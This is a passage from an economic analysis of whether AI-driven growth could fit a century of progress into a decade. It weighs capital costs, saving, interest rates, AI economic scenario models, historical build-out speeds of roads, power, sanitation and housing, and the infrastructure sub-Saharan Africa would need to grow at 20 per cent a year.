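The embodied case is too strict because firms can often combine old and new equipment or run their machines for longer hours. But it is also too optimistic in assuming that all the inventions are ready on the first day, so that every new machine contains the whole century's progress. If the inventions arrived over ten years, owners would also face the problem, raised by Benjamin Jones, of replacing new factories before they wore out.

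### Cheaper capital goods

The calculation so far assumes that buildings and machines cost as much as they do today. If new technology halved their cost, each extra unit of output would take 1.75 units of spending instead of 3.5, and growth would double.

| Cost of capital goods | Growth if 25% of output goes to investment | Growth if 45% does | Investment needed for a century in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
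| As now | 7% | 13% | 76% of output |
| Half | 14% | 26% | 38% |
| A quarter | 29% | 52% | 19% |

So even if all progress were embodied in new capital goods, a century of growth in a decade would be affordable if those goods became about four times cheaper early in that decade. The dispute over capital is largely about whether and how soon AI would make them cheaper to build.

Past progress reduced the cost of equipment much more than the cost of buildings. Greenwood and Jovanovic assume no embodied progress in structures in their estimate. If structures make up half the value of the capital a new economy needs, and their cost doesn't fall, even free equipment would only halve the total cost. Growth would then be limited to 14 per cent a year with normal investment. A new technology can reduce the cost of structures indirectly, as electric motors did by making factories cheaper to build,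 but a better computer chip doesn't obviously make a sewer or an apartment block cheaper.

The amount of capital needed also depends on the type of invention. A new medicine may need only one factory to supply a whole country, while a new kind of transport may need tracks, stations and vehicles across the country. A century of progress concentrated in medicine and software would need much less capital than these calculations suggest, though it might also add less to GDP.

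### Where the savings would come from

Resources for investment have to come from output that people don't consume, at home or abroad. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, and China invested about 45 per cent at the height of its building boom, so the examples use these two shares. No large economy has invested close to 76 per cent.

American businesses invest a smaller share of GDP than either. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) puts US spending on offices, factories, machinery and software, excluding housing, at 4.3 trillion dollars a year. That is about 14 per cent of a GDP of just over 30 trillion.

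Higher investment also requires people to consume less before they see the gains. If a country raised investment from 25 to 76 per cent of output, its people could consume only 24 per cent instead of 75, a cut of about two thirds. With growth of 22 per cent a year, they would need almost six years to get back to their old standard of living. Raising investment to 45 per cent would be much easier. Consumption would fall by about a quarter and recover in less than three years, but the century's growth would take 16 years instead of ten.

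A wartime government might impose the larger cut, but peacetime voters would probably not accept it. Disembodied progress would make the choice much less painful, because it would raise output before people had to save more. If better methods doubled output in the first few years, a country could invest half of the new total and still consume more than before.

Higher returns might also lead people to save more. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, study an economy in which machines can make more machines, and find that the saving rate could rise or fall. A higher return rewards saving, but it also makes savers richer, so they can spend more now and still be well off later. Automation would also shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who currently save more of their income, although retired owners might spend much of theirs.

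Trammell and Korinek also show that, under standard assumptions about how people value future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if the machines keep improving. This supports Binder's view that a fully automated economy would have the resources to expand. The result doesn't settle what happens before full automation, when returns on investment are lower and most people still live on wages.

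A country can invest more than it saves by borrowing abroad. The United States could attract savings from the rest of the world if it offered higher returns, and other countries would then have less to invest. The world as a whole cannot borrow from abroad, so foreign finance can determine where a boom happens but can't fund explosive growth everywhere at once.

### What interest rates suggest

Interest rates give a hint of what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and some reason to borrow, so lenders have to be offered a high return. In the standard model that Trammell and Korinek use, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

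Interest rate = impatience + η × growth in consumption per person

where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 per cent a year and an η of 1, growth of 2 per cent implies an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 22 per cent implies 23 per cent. If η is 2, the rates are 5 and 45 per cent.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI. It adds that the fear of human extinction would have a similar effect, since people who doubt they have a future won't save for it. In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong.

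Growth and interest rates are less closely linked than the formula suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar will be worth less to people in the future. If it means new goods, such as a cure for dementia, people might save their money until they can buy them, which would push interest rates down. People who expect AI to take their jobs may also save more, so that they own some capital when it does.

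Low rates in 2023 are therefore moderate evidence that investors weren't expecting explosive growth, and weaker evidence that it won't happen. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and investors may have changed their minds.

If growth did raise interest rates, it would change what people build. At 3 per cent interest, a house that costs 300,000 dollars and lasts 50 years has to bring in about 11,700 dollars a year to pay for itself, and at 23 per cent it has to bring in about 69,000. The higher rate would hardly affect a machine that pays for itself within a year. Fast growth could therefore bring many new factories but delay homes, sewers and other long-lasting structures, unless governments paid for them or building became much cheaper.

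### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

A recent model from the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company, explicitly includes the supply of capital. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy up to 2030 as a large collection of tasks that either people or capital can perform. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5. AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 per cent of workers. The model excludes rapid progress in robotics.

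Users choose how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms adopt it, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. The three published scenarios differ mainly in these choices. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that involve AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
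| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The companion page, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, puts GDP in the extreme scenario at 44.4 trillion dollars. This is close to the 44 trillion that Jack Clark cited in October as the company's projection for 2030. If they are the same figure, the number Clark cited comes from the most extreme of three scenarios and isn't a forecast. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

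Faster research contributes very little to these results. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues call this a probable lower bound, because the model leaves out some ways research and automation could speed each other up. Nearly all the growth comes from AI doing existing work and from the capital this requires.

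The model assumes that for every 1 per cent rise in the price of renting capital, the capital stock ends up 3 per cent larger, which means an elasticity of capital supply of 3. It doesn't track the saving needed to fund that capital. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this elasticity is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and install within a year or two.

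The extreme scenario shrinks considerably if capital is harder to obtain.

| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP compared with no AI | Capital stock | Average wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21.3% | +33.5% | −9.2% | 10.3% |
| 3 (main result) | +32.4% | +56.3% | +9.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | +37.2% | +67.1% | +18.3% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited supply at a fixed return | +43.3% | +82.2% | +30.1% | 6.5% |

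With an elasticity of 1, average growth between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 falls from about 10 per cent a year to between 7 and 8 per cent. Workers lose even more, because they have less new equipment to work with and the owners of scarce capital can charge more for it. The elasticity matters less in the substantial scenario, where GDP ends up between 6.4 and 10 per cent higher.

Even an elasticity of 1 may be too high for the extreme scenario. In this model the capital stock is normally worth 3.5 years of output, so a 56 per cent increase is worth almost two years of the GDP that the United States would have without AI. Most of that capital would have to be added in the three and a half years after mid-2026. This would take roughly half of the country's GDP, on top of ordinary investment of about a quarter. With an elasticity of 1, the extra investment would still be about 30 per cent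 of GDP. Foreign investors could supply some of it, and cheaper computing equipment would reduce the cost, but current saving rates give no reason to expect that so much capital would be available by 2030.

The model also leaves out the link between growth and interest rates. Korinek and colleagues note that including it could raise the return on capital substantially, and they plan to add it to a later version. If savers demanded a higher return because they expected to be richer, companies would build less.

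### How much investment would be worthwhile

Epoch AI's *GATE* model calculates how much a society should invest. In the model, a planner divides output between consumption, AI and other capital to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

According to Epoch AI, the best choice for the model's planner in 2025 was to invest 25 trillion dollars in AI, or 24 per cent of the world's output. The amount is so large because workers around the world earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, and enabling machines to do their work even a year or two sooner would be worth trillions.

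Actual spending was about a fiftieth of that. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent nearly half a trillion dollars on capital in 2025, some of it unrelated to AI. Their spending had grown by 70 per cent a year since early 2023. At that pace, it would take more than seven years to reach 25 trillion dollars.

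Wider measures of AI investment give similar totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* puts the total at 582 billion dollars, including mergers and share sales, which don't necessarily build anything. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) includes private companies and firms outside the United States, which the usual estimates omit. A trillion dollars would be only a twenty-fifth of the amount recommended in GATE for 2025.

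To explain the gap, Epoch AI's researchers first allowed for AI companies keeping only part of the value they create, but this barely changed the result. When they added investors' doubts about how much work AI could ever automate, the best level of investment fell to about 15 per cent of world output, or roughly 16 trillion dollars. They also suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may be slow to believe in something so unusual. They conclude that current investment may well be too low, but they can't identify the main cause of the gap, and they accept that the model could be wrong in ways that investors can see.

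With its default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 per cent in 2027, which Epoch AI itself considers extremely unlikely. The model also assumes that adding computing power will reliably lead to the automation of every task, and it has no separate account of robots. A company that doubted whether more chips would ever automate physical work, such as laying pipes or wiring houses, would have good reason to spend less than the model's planner does.

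The world now invests about a quarter of its output in everything from power stations to housing. To spend another 24 per cent of output on AI, as the planner would, people would have to cut their consumption by about a third or give up nearly all other investment.

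## How fast roads, power, sanitation and housing have been built

Even a country that can afford new infrastructure needs time to build it. To fit a century of growth into ten years, output would have to grow by 22 per cent a year, and roads, power and housing would have to double every 3.5 years to keep pace. A few networks have grown faster, but nearly all were very small at the time.

The American Interstate highways show how much a network's growth rate depends on its starting size. Builders opened 3,595 km in 1957 and 3,689 km in 1966, according to official figures in Public Purpose's *USA Interstate Highway System*. These additions enlarged the network by 82 per cent in 1957 but by only 11 per cent in 1966.

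The table lists some of the fastest well-documented cases. It splits three of them into two stages because they grew much faster when they were small. Some rows measure length or output, and others measure the share of homes or people with a service. The figures for Paris, South Korea, Singapore and West Germany are approximate.

| System | Start | End | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
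| Roads: US Interstates | 4,379 km (1956) | 34,114 km (1965) | 9 | 26% | 3 years |
| Roads: US Interstates | 34,114 km (1965) | 64,819 km (1980) | 15 | 4.4% | 16 years |
| Roads: China's expressways | 500 km (1990) | 16,300 km (2000) | 10 | 42% | 2 years |
| Roads: China's expressways | 16,300 km (2000) | 199,000 km (2025) | 25 | 10.5% | 6.9 years |
| Power: US homes with electricity | 8% (1907) | 79% (1940) | 33 | 7.2% | 10 years |
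| Power: US farms with electricity | 11% (1935) | 77% (1950) | 15 | 14% | 5.3 years |
| Power: electricity generated in China | 1,356 TWh (2000) | 4,207 TWh (2010) | 10 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| Power: electricity generated in China | 4,207 TWh (2010) | 10,575 TWh (2025) | 15 | 6.3% | 11 years |
| Sanitation: Paris sewers | 140 km (1852) | 560 km (1869) | 17 | 8.5% | 8.5 years |
| Sanitation: South Koreans connected to sewage treatment | 33% (1990) | 70% (2000) | 10 | 7.8% | 9.2 years |
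| Sanitation: rural Indian homes with toilets, official count | 39% (2014) | 100% (2019) | 5 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Housing: floor space in Chinese cities | 1.15 billion m² (1978) | 32.4 billion m² (2018) | 40 | 8.7% | 8.3 years |
| Housing: Singaporeans in public flats | 9% (1960) | 81% (1985) | 25 | 9.2% | 7.9 years |
| Housing: West German homes | 10 million (1950) | 16 million (1960) | 10 | 4.8% | 15 years |

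Only the two young motorway networks and India's toilets came close to 22 per cent a year or beat it, and household surveys cast doubt on the Indian count. Among systems that were already large, the fastest in the table is China's electricity supply, which grew by 12 per cent a year between 2000 and 2010. (A terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kilowatt-hours.)

### Roads

China had about 100 km of expressway in 1988 and 16,300 km in 2000, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Length of Transportation Routes*. It had 199,000 km at the end of 2025, Xinhua reported in *China's expressway length reaches 199,000 km* (2026). Builders added about 1,600 km a year in the 1990s, 4,800 km a year between 2000 and 2006, and 8,100 km a year after that. But the network's percentage growth slowed over these periods, from 42 per cent a year to 19 and then to 8. China's State Council reported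 that about 8,000 km was expected to be added in 2025, an increase of about 4 per cent.

Like other low growth late in a build-out, this slowdown is weak evidence about how fast people could build if they needed to. A country that already has motorways between its cities has less use for more of them. China's expressway network overtook the US Interstates in length in 2011 and passed 100,000 km in 2013, although planners had originally aimed for 85,000, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Length of the Interstate Highway System and of the Chinese Expressway System*.

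The Interstates also slowed as they neared completion, but had fallen behind schedule well before that. A study for President Eisenhower estimated that an adequate network would take 12 years and cost 325 billion dollars at 2025 prices, according to Clark's *Connecting and opening up the nation through infrastructure investment*. Twelve years after Congress approved the programme in 1956, about 65 per cent of the eventual network was open. The final bill, in 1991, was about 700 billion dollars.

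Part of the reason is that people came to expect more of roads. Weiss (2008), in *How Many Interstate Programs Were There?*, calls the first stage of the programme "Build Basic Freeways Fast". Engineers later added wider medians, safer interchanges and noise barriers, and from about 1970 they also had to study and reduce environmental damage. The cost per mile rose from 4 million dollars in 1959 to 20 million in 1979, while general prices rose about 2.5-fold, so the real cost roughly doubled. Richer countries may want still more from their infrastructure, which would offset some of the savings from better technology.

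### Power

The first commercial central power station in the United States opened in New York in 1882. The course slides *The System Builders* report that 8 per cent of American homes had electricity a quarter of a century later, and 34.7 per cent in 1920. The 1940 census found electric lights in 78.7 per cent of occupied homes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. By 1950 the share was 94 per cent, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. The number of homes was rising too, so the number with electricity grew somewhat faster than these shares suggest.

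Farms were the last to get electricity. Only 10.9 per cent had it in 1935, but the share passed 77 per cent in 1950 and reached 95 per cent in 1957, according to the Rural Electrification Administration's *Rural Lines—USA*. Some of the rise occurred because many small farms closed. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* that electricity took from the 1880s until about 1960 to bring large productivity gains to every sector of the American economy.

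China's record is more impressive because its power system was already one of the largest in the world. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Electricity Balance Sheet* shows that output tripled between 2000 and 2010. Growth of 22 per cent a year would have raised it more than sevenfold. Growth then halved to about 6 per cent a year, even though the average yearly increase rose from 285 TWh to 425 TWh. Output reached 10,575 TWh in 2025, according to the bureau's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

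### Sanitation and housing

Sewers have grown more slowly than motorways or power grids. London began its main drainage system in 1859 and took about 16 years to finish it. In Paris, the sewers roughly quadrupled in length during Haussmann's rebuilding, growing by 8.5 per cent a year. South Korea had excavators, precast pipes and far more money when it extended sewage treatment in the 1990s, yet the share of people connected rose by only 7.8 per cent a year. The comparison is rough, since treatment plants do more than a brick tunnel that empties into a river, but more than a century of better machinery doesn't seem to have raised the growth rate.

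India's campaign from 2014 to 2019 looks much faster. The government paid poor rural households 12,000 rupees each to build a toilet and counted about 100 million new ones in five years. Most of them empty into pits beside the house, so nobody had to dig up streets or build treatment works, and millions of households could build at the same time. The official count also overstates the result. India's national health survey found that the share of households with a toilet to use rose from 61 per cent in 2015–16 to 81 per cent in 2019–21, which is growth of about 6 per cent a year.

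China again has the longest period of rapid growth in housing. According to official figures, average floor space per person in its cities rose from 6.7 square metres in 1978 to 39 in 2018, while the urban population grew from 172 million to about 830 million. Together, these figures imply a 28-fold increase in total urban housing floor space. Some of that increase came from existing homes in villages that officials reclassified as urban when cities spread around them.

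Singapore's Housing and Development Board started in 1960, when 9 per cent of the population lived in public flats, and by 1985 it housed four in five. Many of these people moved out of shacks and crowded shophouses that the government then cleared, so total housing grew more slowly than the number of public flats. West Germany's 4.8 per cent a year is therefore a better guide to how fast a country can add to a large existing stock. West Germany had strong reasons to hurry, because bombing had destroyed much of its cities and millions of refugees had arrived from the east.

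### How long a network takes to spread

Growth rates depend heavily on the years chosen. *Time for a Change* (Grübler, 1996) avoids this problem by measuring how long a technology takes to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of its full extent. It found that American canals took 31 years, railways 55 and surfaced roads 64. The total length of each network followed an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its full extent.

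The curve he fitted to the canals is called a logistic curve, and it links these durations to growth rates:

Growth = b × (1 − share already built), where b = 4.4 / years from 10 to 90 per cent

By this formula, canals initially grew at about 14 per cent a year, railways at 8 and surfaced roads at 7. Each rate had halved by the time the network was half complete. To go from 10 to 90 per cent complete in ten years, a network would initially have to grow at about 44 per cent a year.

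Grübler expects larger systems to spread more slowly. Railways and roads fit this pattern, as they spread more slowly than canals and their networks were roughly 10 and 100 times as long. More recent networks have spread faster. The Interstates took about 20 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, and electricity on American farms took about 18. China's expressways had about 10 per cent of their present length in 2001 and 85 per cent in 2021, so they took little longer than the Interstates even though the network is almost three times as long. Size seems to matter less when a government decides to build a whole network and arranges the money for it.

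Equipment that wears out quickly can spread faster still. Cars replaced horses on American roads in 12 years by Grübler's measure, and catalytic converters spread through the car fleet in the same time. He thinks this is because horses and cars both last about 10 to 12 years, so owners were due to buy a replacement anyway. A new kind of robot or vehicle might therefore reach most users within a decade. Sewers and apartment blocks last several decades, and replacing them at that pace would mean demolishing many that still work.

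How fast one technology spreads also depends on others. Grübler shows that American railways grew together with the telegraph, and the road network with the pipelines that carried its fuel. If AI made power stations much quicker to build but not transmission lines, the stations still could not deliver their electricity until the lines were finished.

His measure also leaves out the time before a technology goes on sale. Among several hundred major innovations over two centuries, this stage usually took another 15 to 40 years. Faster research could shorten it a great deal, and it may be the stage where compressed progress helps most.

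### Catch-up growth as a natural experiment

For decades, poor countries have been able to copy nearly a century of existing technology, including the power grid, the water treatment plant and reinforced concrete, and the designs were mostly free. Their history is the nearest thing to an experiment in which an economy receives a century of technology all at once.

The fastest sustained economic growth has been close to 10 per cent a year. Japan's economy grew by 9 to 10 per cent a year from the mid-1950s until 1973. South Korea, Taiwan and China grew about as fast for three decades.

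| Economy | Period | GDP growth per year | Investment as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Early 1960s to mid-1990s | About 9% | About 15%, rising to nearly 40% |
| Taiwan | Early 1960s to mid-1990s | About 9% | About 20%, with a peak of about a third |
| China | 1978 to 2009 | 9.7% | About 38%, rising to about 45% |

The Chinese growth rate comes from Routes/Roads' *Highway development in China*. At that rate, an economy doubles every seven and a half years and becomes almost 18 times as large in 31 years. This is exceptionally fast, but less than half the rate needed to fit a century of growth into ten years.

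Investment helps to explain why growth was no faster. On average, these economies invested roughly 3 to 4 units for every extra unit of yearly output, close to the 3.5 units in the simple case where all progress comes in new equipment. At that ratio, growth of 22 per cent a year would take investment of about two thirds of GDP or more. The economist Alwyn Young estimated that total factor productivity supplied less than 2 percentage points of South Korea's growth of about 10 per cent a year between 1966 and 1990. More capital, workers and schooling supplied the rest. Better technology made much of this investment worthwhile, so Young's estimate understates the importance of technology, but Koreans still had to build the factories and educate the workers.

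Amodei's "dream scenario" of 20 per cent growth in poor countries adds the gains from new technology to growth at East Asia's pace. But East Asia's 10 per cent growth already reflected the rapid adoption of foreign technology, so the two parts overlap. To reach 20 per cent, new technology would have to raise growth in today's poor countries much more than the whole of twentieth-century industry raised it in South Korea.

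Catch-up growth became faster over time, but the trend has stalled since China's take-off. Output per person took about 58 years to double in Britain from 1780 and 47 in the United States from 1839, but only 11 in South Korea from 1966 and about 10 in China from 1977. Each latecomer had more technology to copy, so if AI adds another century of technology, the next country might grow faster still. However, countries that started after China have had computers, mobile phones and the internet, and none of them has sustained growth well above 10 per cent by building up its whole economy.

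Guyana is the obvious exception, but its growth came from oil. The country of about 800,000 people began pumping from a giant offshore field in December 2019. Its GDP grew by an average of about 40 per cent a year between 2020 and 2024, to more than five times its earlier size. Foreign companies financed the work, and Asian shipyards built the floating platforms. They could raise output quickly because Guyana's economy was so small compared with the industries that supplied it. The non-oil economy, which includes the country's roads and houses, grew at roughly 10 to 13 per cent a year in the later part of the boom.

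A small region could repeat this with AI by importing robots and chips and counting their output as its own, but the world as a whole has nowhere to import them from.

Catch-up growth has an important flaw as an experiment, because many poor countries have lacked engineers, honest officials and sound policies as well as technology. Most have never grown at anything like 10 per cent a year. If those shortages were the real limit, AI might relieve them. But growth stayed near 10 per cent even in South Korea, Taiwan and China, which overcame these problems best and had plenty of workers because tens of millions of people were leaving the land.

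### Can AI beat the historical record?

Sceptics treat these figures as close to an upper limit. Many countries with different political systems and levels of technology have tried to build quickly, and none has doubled a large stock of roads, power and housing every three or four years.

People who expect faster growth reply that every past builder relied on human labour, skill and judgement. Binder's industrial explosion, for example, begins only after machines can do all the work, which has not been true of any past economy. The historical record can't refute a forecast about such an economy. It is a better guide to the years before full automation, when AI supplies advice and designs but people still do most of the digging, lifting and wiring.

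Rural electrification in the United States is a good test of what better decisions alone can achieve. By 1915 engineers could send power 100 miles, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station. For the next 20 years the industry doubted that rural lines would be profitable. Power companies typically asked farmers for $2,000 to $3,000 per mile of line. The engineer Morris Cooke and a small staff added up the cost of labour and materials, and in 1933 showed that a mile could cost $300 to $1,500 less than the companies claimed.

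The federal government began lending for rural lines in 1935, with Cooke in charge. His agency first expected power companies to apply for the loans, but they proposed rates he considered too high, so most of the money went to cooperatives that farmers set up. The share of farms with electricity rose from a tenth to more than three quarters in 15 years, despite a world war. The basic technology was already decades old, and although cheaper construction methods helped, the main changes were in finance and organisation.

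This supports the view that poor decisions had held building back. An AI adviser might have found Cooke's answer in 1915, but it would have had more trouble with the rest of the job. Congress had to approve the money. Many states had no law allowing electric cooperatives, so the agency's lawyers drafted a model act, which 23 states had followed by 1940. Volunteers went from farm to farm asking for a 5-dollar fee, and some people worried about owing money to the government. AI could draft the laws and plan the routes in minutes, but people would still have to agree to them.

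China opened more than 25,000 km of dedicated high-speed railway lines between 2008 and 2019, far more than the rest of the world had in operation. The World Bank (2019) named long-term planning and standard designs among the main reasons for this success. Other countries could copy these methods without AI, but few have done so on this scale, which suggests that knowing what to do is only part of the problem.

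The pace of past building also depended on how much people chose to spend. Americans spent 700 billion dollars on the Interstates over about 35 years, or 20 billion a year, which was well under 1 per cent of GDP throughout. They could probably have finished much sooner by spending more each year, so the record for any one system does not show the fastest pace physically possible. However, a century of growth in a decade would require fast building in every system at once, and the projects would compete for the same steel, cement and workers. GDP growth is a better measure of building across all systems, so the East Asian figure of about 10 per cent matters more than the 42 per cent growth of China's early expressways.

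#### The Second World War

A whole economy can grow faster for a while, as the United States did during the Second World War. American factories made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling production every year on average. The first Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, took about eight months each to build, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks. Real GDP grew by about 15 per cent a year between 1940 and 1944, a total rise of more than 75 per cent.

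The country began the war with a lot of spare labour and industrial capacity. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, many factories were underused, and millions of women later took paid jobs. Plentiful machine labour could play a similar part in an AI boom, so the comparison gives the optimists some support. But that labour would still need plant and equipment. In 1940 much of the plant already existed, and car makers could switch to making aircraft and tanks.

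The government also held back nearly everything else. Car makers stopped producing for civilians, and officials restricted house building and new power lines. Wartime controls kept most farms without electricity until the main limits on line building began to lift in May 1945. Clark notes that the war brought roads, power and more than 20 military bases to the South. But the fastest gains came in weapons and ships, which fits Binder's model, in which machinery comes first and homes later. GDP growth is also hard to interpret because the government bought so much of the output at prices it controlled.

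#### Solar power

Solar power is the best recent evidence that a large stock of infrastructure can grow very fast in peacetime. World solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts (GW) in 2010 to nearly 1,900 GW by the end of 2024. It grew by more than 30 per cent a year, doubling about every two and a half years, and official forecasts were repeatedly too low.

China accounts for much of this. Its solar capacity grew by 35 per cent in 2025, to 1,202 GW, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. The increase of about 314 GW equalled 9 per cent of China's total generating capacity at the start of the year.

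Solar panels suit rapid growth because factories make identical copies and each generation costs less than the last. Crews can install thousands at once, and each section starts to earn money as soon as it is connected. Aircraft, Liberty ships and India's pit toilets had some of the same advantages. If AI helps to turn houses, bridges or small power stations into factory products, their growth rate could move closer to that of solar. A sewer or a metro tunnel has to fit the ground and the buildings around it, so less of it can be made in a factory.

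Electricity output has grown far more slowly than solar capacity. China generated only 4.8 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, although its total generating capacity rose by 16 per cent. Panels produce nothing at night and little in bad weather, so a gigawatt of solar capacity in China generates about a quarter as much electricity a year as a gigawatt of coal or gas. Solar power supplied around 70 per cent of the growth in output, while generation from coal and gas fell slightly.

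Chinese builders could have done more that year. Cement production fell by 6.9 per cent, crude steel by 4.4 per cent and the output of construction firms by 1.1 per cent, mainly because of the slump in the property market. A country that needed power more could have moved some of those workers and materials into energy. The 4.8 per cent therefore reflects demand as well as how fast China can build.

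To increase its electricity supply by 22 per cent in a year through solar power alone, China would need roughly 2,000 GW of new panels, more than six times what it installed in 2025. Chinese factories made 833 GW of solar cells that year, so they would have to make about two and a half times as many and export none. Installers would also need land, cables, batteries and crews for all the panels. Sustaining that growth would require 22 per cent more of everything the next year.

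## What 20 per cent growth would require in sub-Saharan Africa

Sub-Saharan Africa has more to gain from compressed progress than any other region, but it has less infrastructure to build on. The World Bank's *Africa* page puts the region's growth in 2026 at 4.3 per cent, or 1.8 per cent per person. In Amodei's dream scenario, growth of 20 per cent a year would bring the region to China's current income per person within 5 to 10 years.

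### Would the region reach China's income?

At 20 per cent growth a year, output would be 6.2 times its present level after ten years. The region's population is growing by about 2.5 per cent a year and would be 28 per cent larger by then. Output per person would therefore be 2.2 times its present level after five years and 4.8 times after ten.

Whether that is enough depends on how one compares the two economies. Economists can convert incomes at the exchange rate, which gives a comparison at market prices, or they can also adjust for the lower cost of rent, food and haircuts in poor countries, which gives a comparison at purchasing power and a smaller gap.

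| 2024 income per person | Sub-Saharan Africa | China | Years to reach China's level | Share of China's level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market prices | $1,533 | $13,314 | 13.7 | 56% |
| Purchasing power | About $4,500 | $23,846 | 10.6 | 91% |

The region's market-price figure comes from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita*, and China's from StatisticsTimes' *China GDP per capita* (2026). China's purchasing-power figure comes from Trading Economics' *China GDP per capita PPP*. The region's purchasing-power average is approximate.

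Amodei's claim is therefore nearly right at purchasing power, if he means the full ten years, but too optimistic at market prices. He started from a round figure of 2,000 dollars for the region, which would reach China's market-price income in a little over ten years at 20 per cent annual growth with no population growth. But the region's actual income fell from 1,865 dollars in 2022 to 1,533 in 2024, largely because the Nigerian naira and some other currencies lost much of their value. The market-price gap might still close faster than the table suggests, because wages and prices usually rise relative to those abroad as a country gets richer.

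Five years is too short on either measure, because income per person would have to grow by about 40 per cent a year at purchasing power parity and 54 per cent at market prices.

Income per person also varies widely across the region. The country ranking *GDP per capita, PPP* lists 13,599 dollars for South Africa and 1,504 for the Democratic Republic of Congo. If income per person grew at the same rate in both countries, South Africa would reach China's level in under four years, while Congo would take more than 17.

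### From income to power lines and houses

After ten years of 20 per cent growth, the region would have an income of about 21,800 dollars per person at purchasing power parity. Brazil, at roughly 20,000 dollars, is a reasonable guide to the infrastructure that goes with that income. China is a more demanding comparison, because its heavy industry uses a lot of electricity and its government has built many roads.

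Figures from two sources imply that sub-Saharan Africa now uses about 350 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per person a year, roughly as much as one refrigerator. Brazil uses about 3,000 kWh per person and China about 7,500. Creamer Media's *Worrying outlier* (2024), using data from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the 2023 average at 530 kWh for Africa and 190 kWh without South Africa, though the lower figure makes sense only if it also excludes North Africa. ESI Africa's *Africa electricity demand accelerates as access expands, IEA says* (2026) reports that South Africa uses about a quarter of the continent's electricity and that African demand grew by 4 per cent in 2024 and 5.2 per cent in 2025.

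Nobody keeps a good current count of the region's paved roads. National figures, many of them old, suggest roughly 450,000 km, about a third of it in South Africa. That is 0.35 km per thousand people, compared with about 1 km in Brazil and 3.5 km in China.

Safely managed sanitation means a toilet that a household doesn't share with other households, with waste that is treated elsewhere or safely disposed of on site. About a quarter of people in the region have it, compared with roughly half in Brazil and two thirds in China.

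About 560 million people in the region live in cities, and by UN-Habitat's definition around half of them live in slums, where homes lack necessities such as solid walls, enough space, clean water or secure tenure. At four people to a home, the cities have about 70 million adequate homes. If half the region's population lives in cities in ten years, as present trends suggest, housing everyone in them adequately would take about 208 million homes. The housing comparison with China uses China's urban share of 66 per cent, from the United Nations' *SDG 6 snapshot in China*.

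The table shows what the region would have to add for a population that grows from 1.3 billion to 1.66 billion.

| System | Now | Target in ten years | Average addition per year | Growth per year | Growth per year to match China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 455 TWh | 4,990 TWh | 450 TWh | 27% | 39% |
| Paved roads | 450,000 km | 1.66 million km | 120,000 km | 14% | 29% |
| People with safely managed sanitation | 325 million | 830 million | 51 million | 10% | 13% |
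| Adequate urban homes | 70 million | 208 million | 14 million | 11.5% | 15% |

Electricity is by far the hardest of the four. On average, the region would have to add as much electricity each year as it now uses in total. Its power system is small, which makes high percentage growth easier, but the required growth of 27 per cent a year is more than twice the rate China managed in the 2000s.

The other three would have to grow simultaneously at rates close to or above the best that large countries have sustained. Sanitation has the lowest growth rate in the table, but even that is far above the current pace. Worldwide, 1.2 billion people gained safely managed sanitation between 2015 and 2024, or about 130 million a year, according to UNICEF's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000-2024* (2025). Sub-Saharan Africa alone would need 51 million a year. Low-income countries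 would have to move 18 times as fast as they do now just to give everyone a basic toilet by 2030.

### The bill

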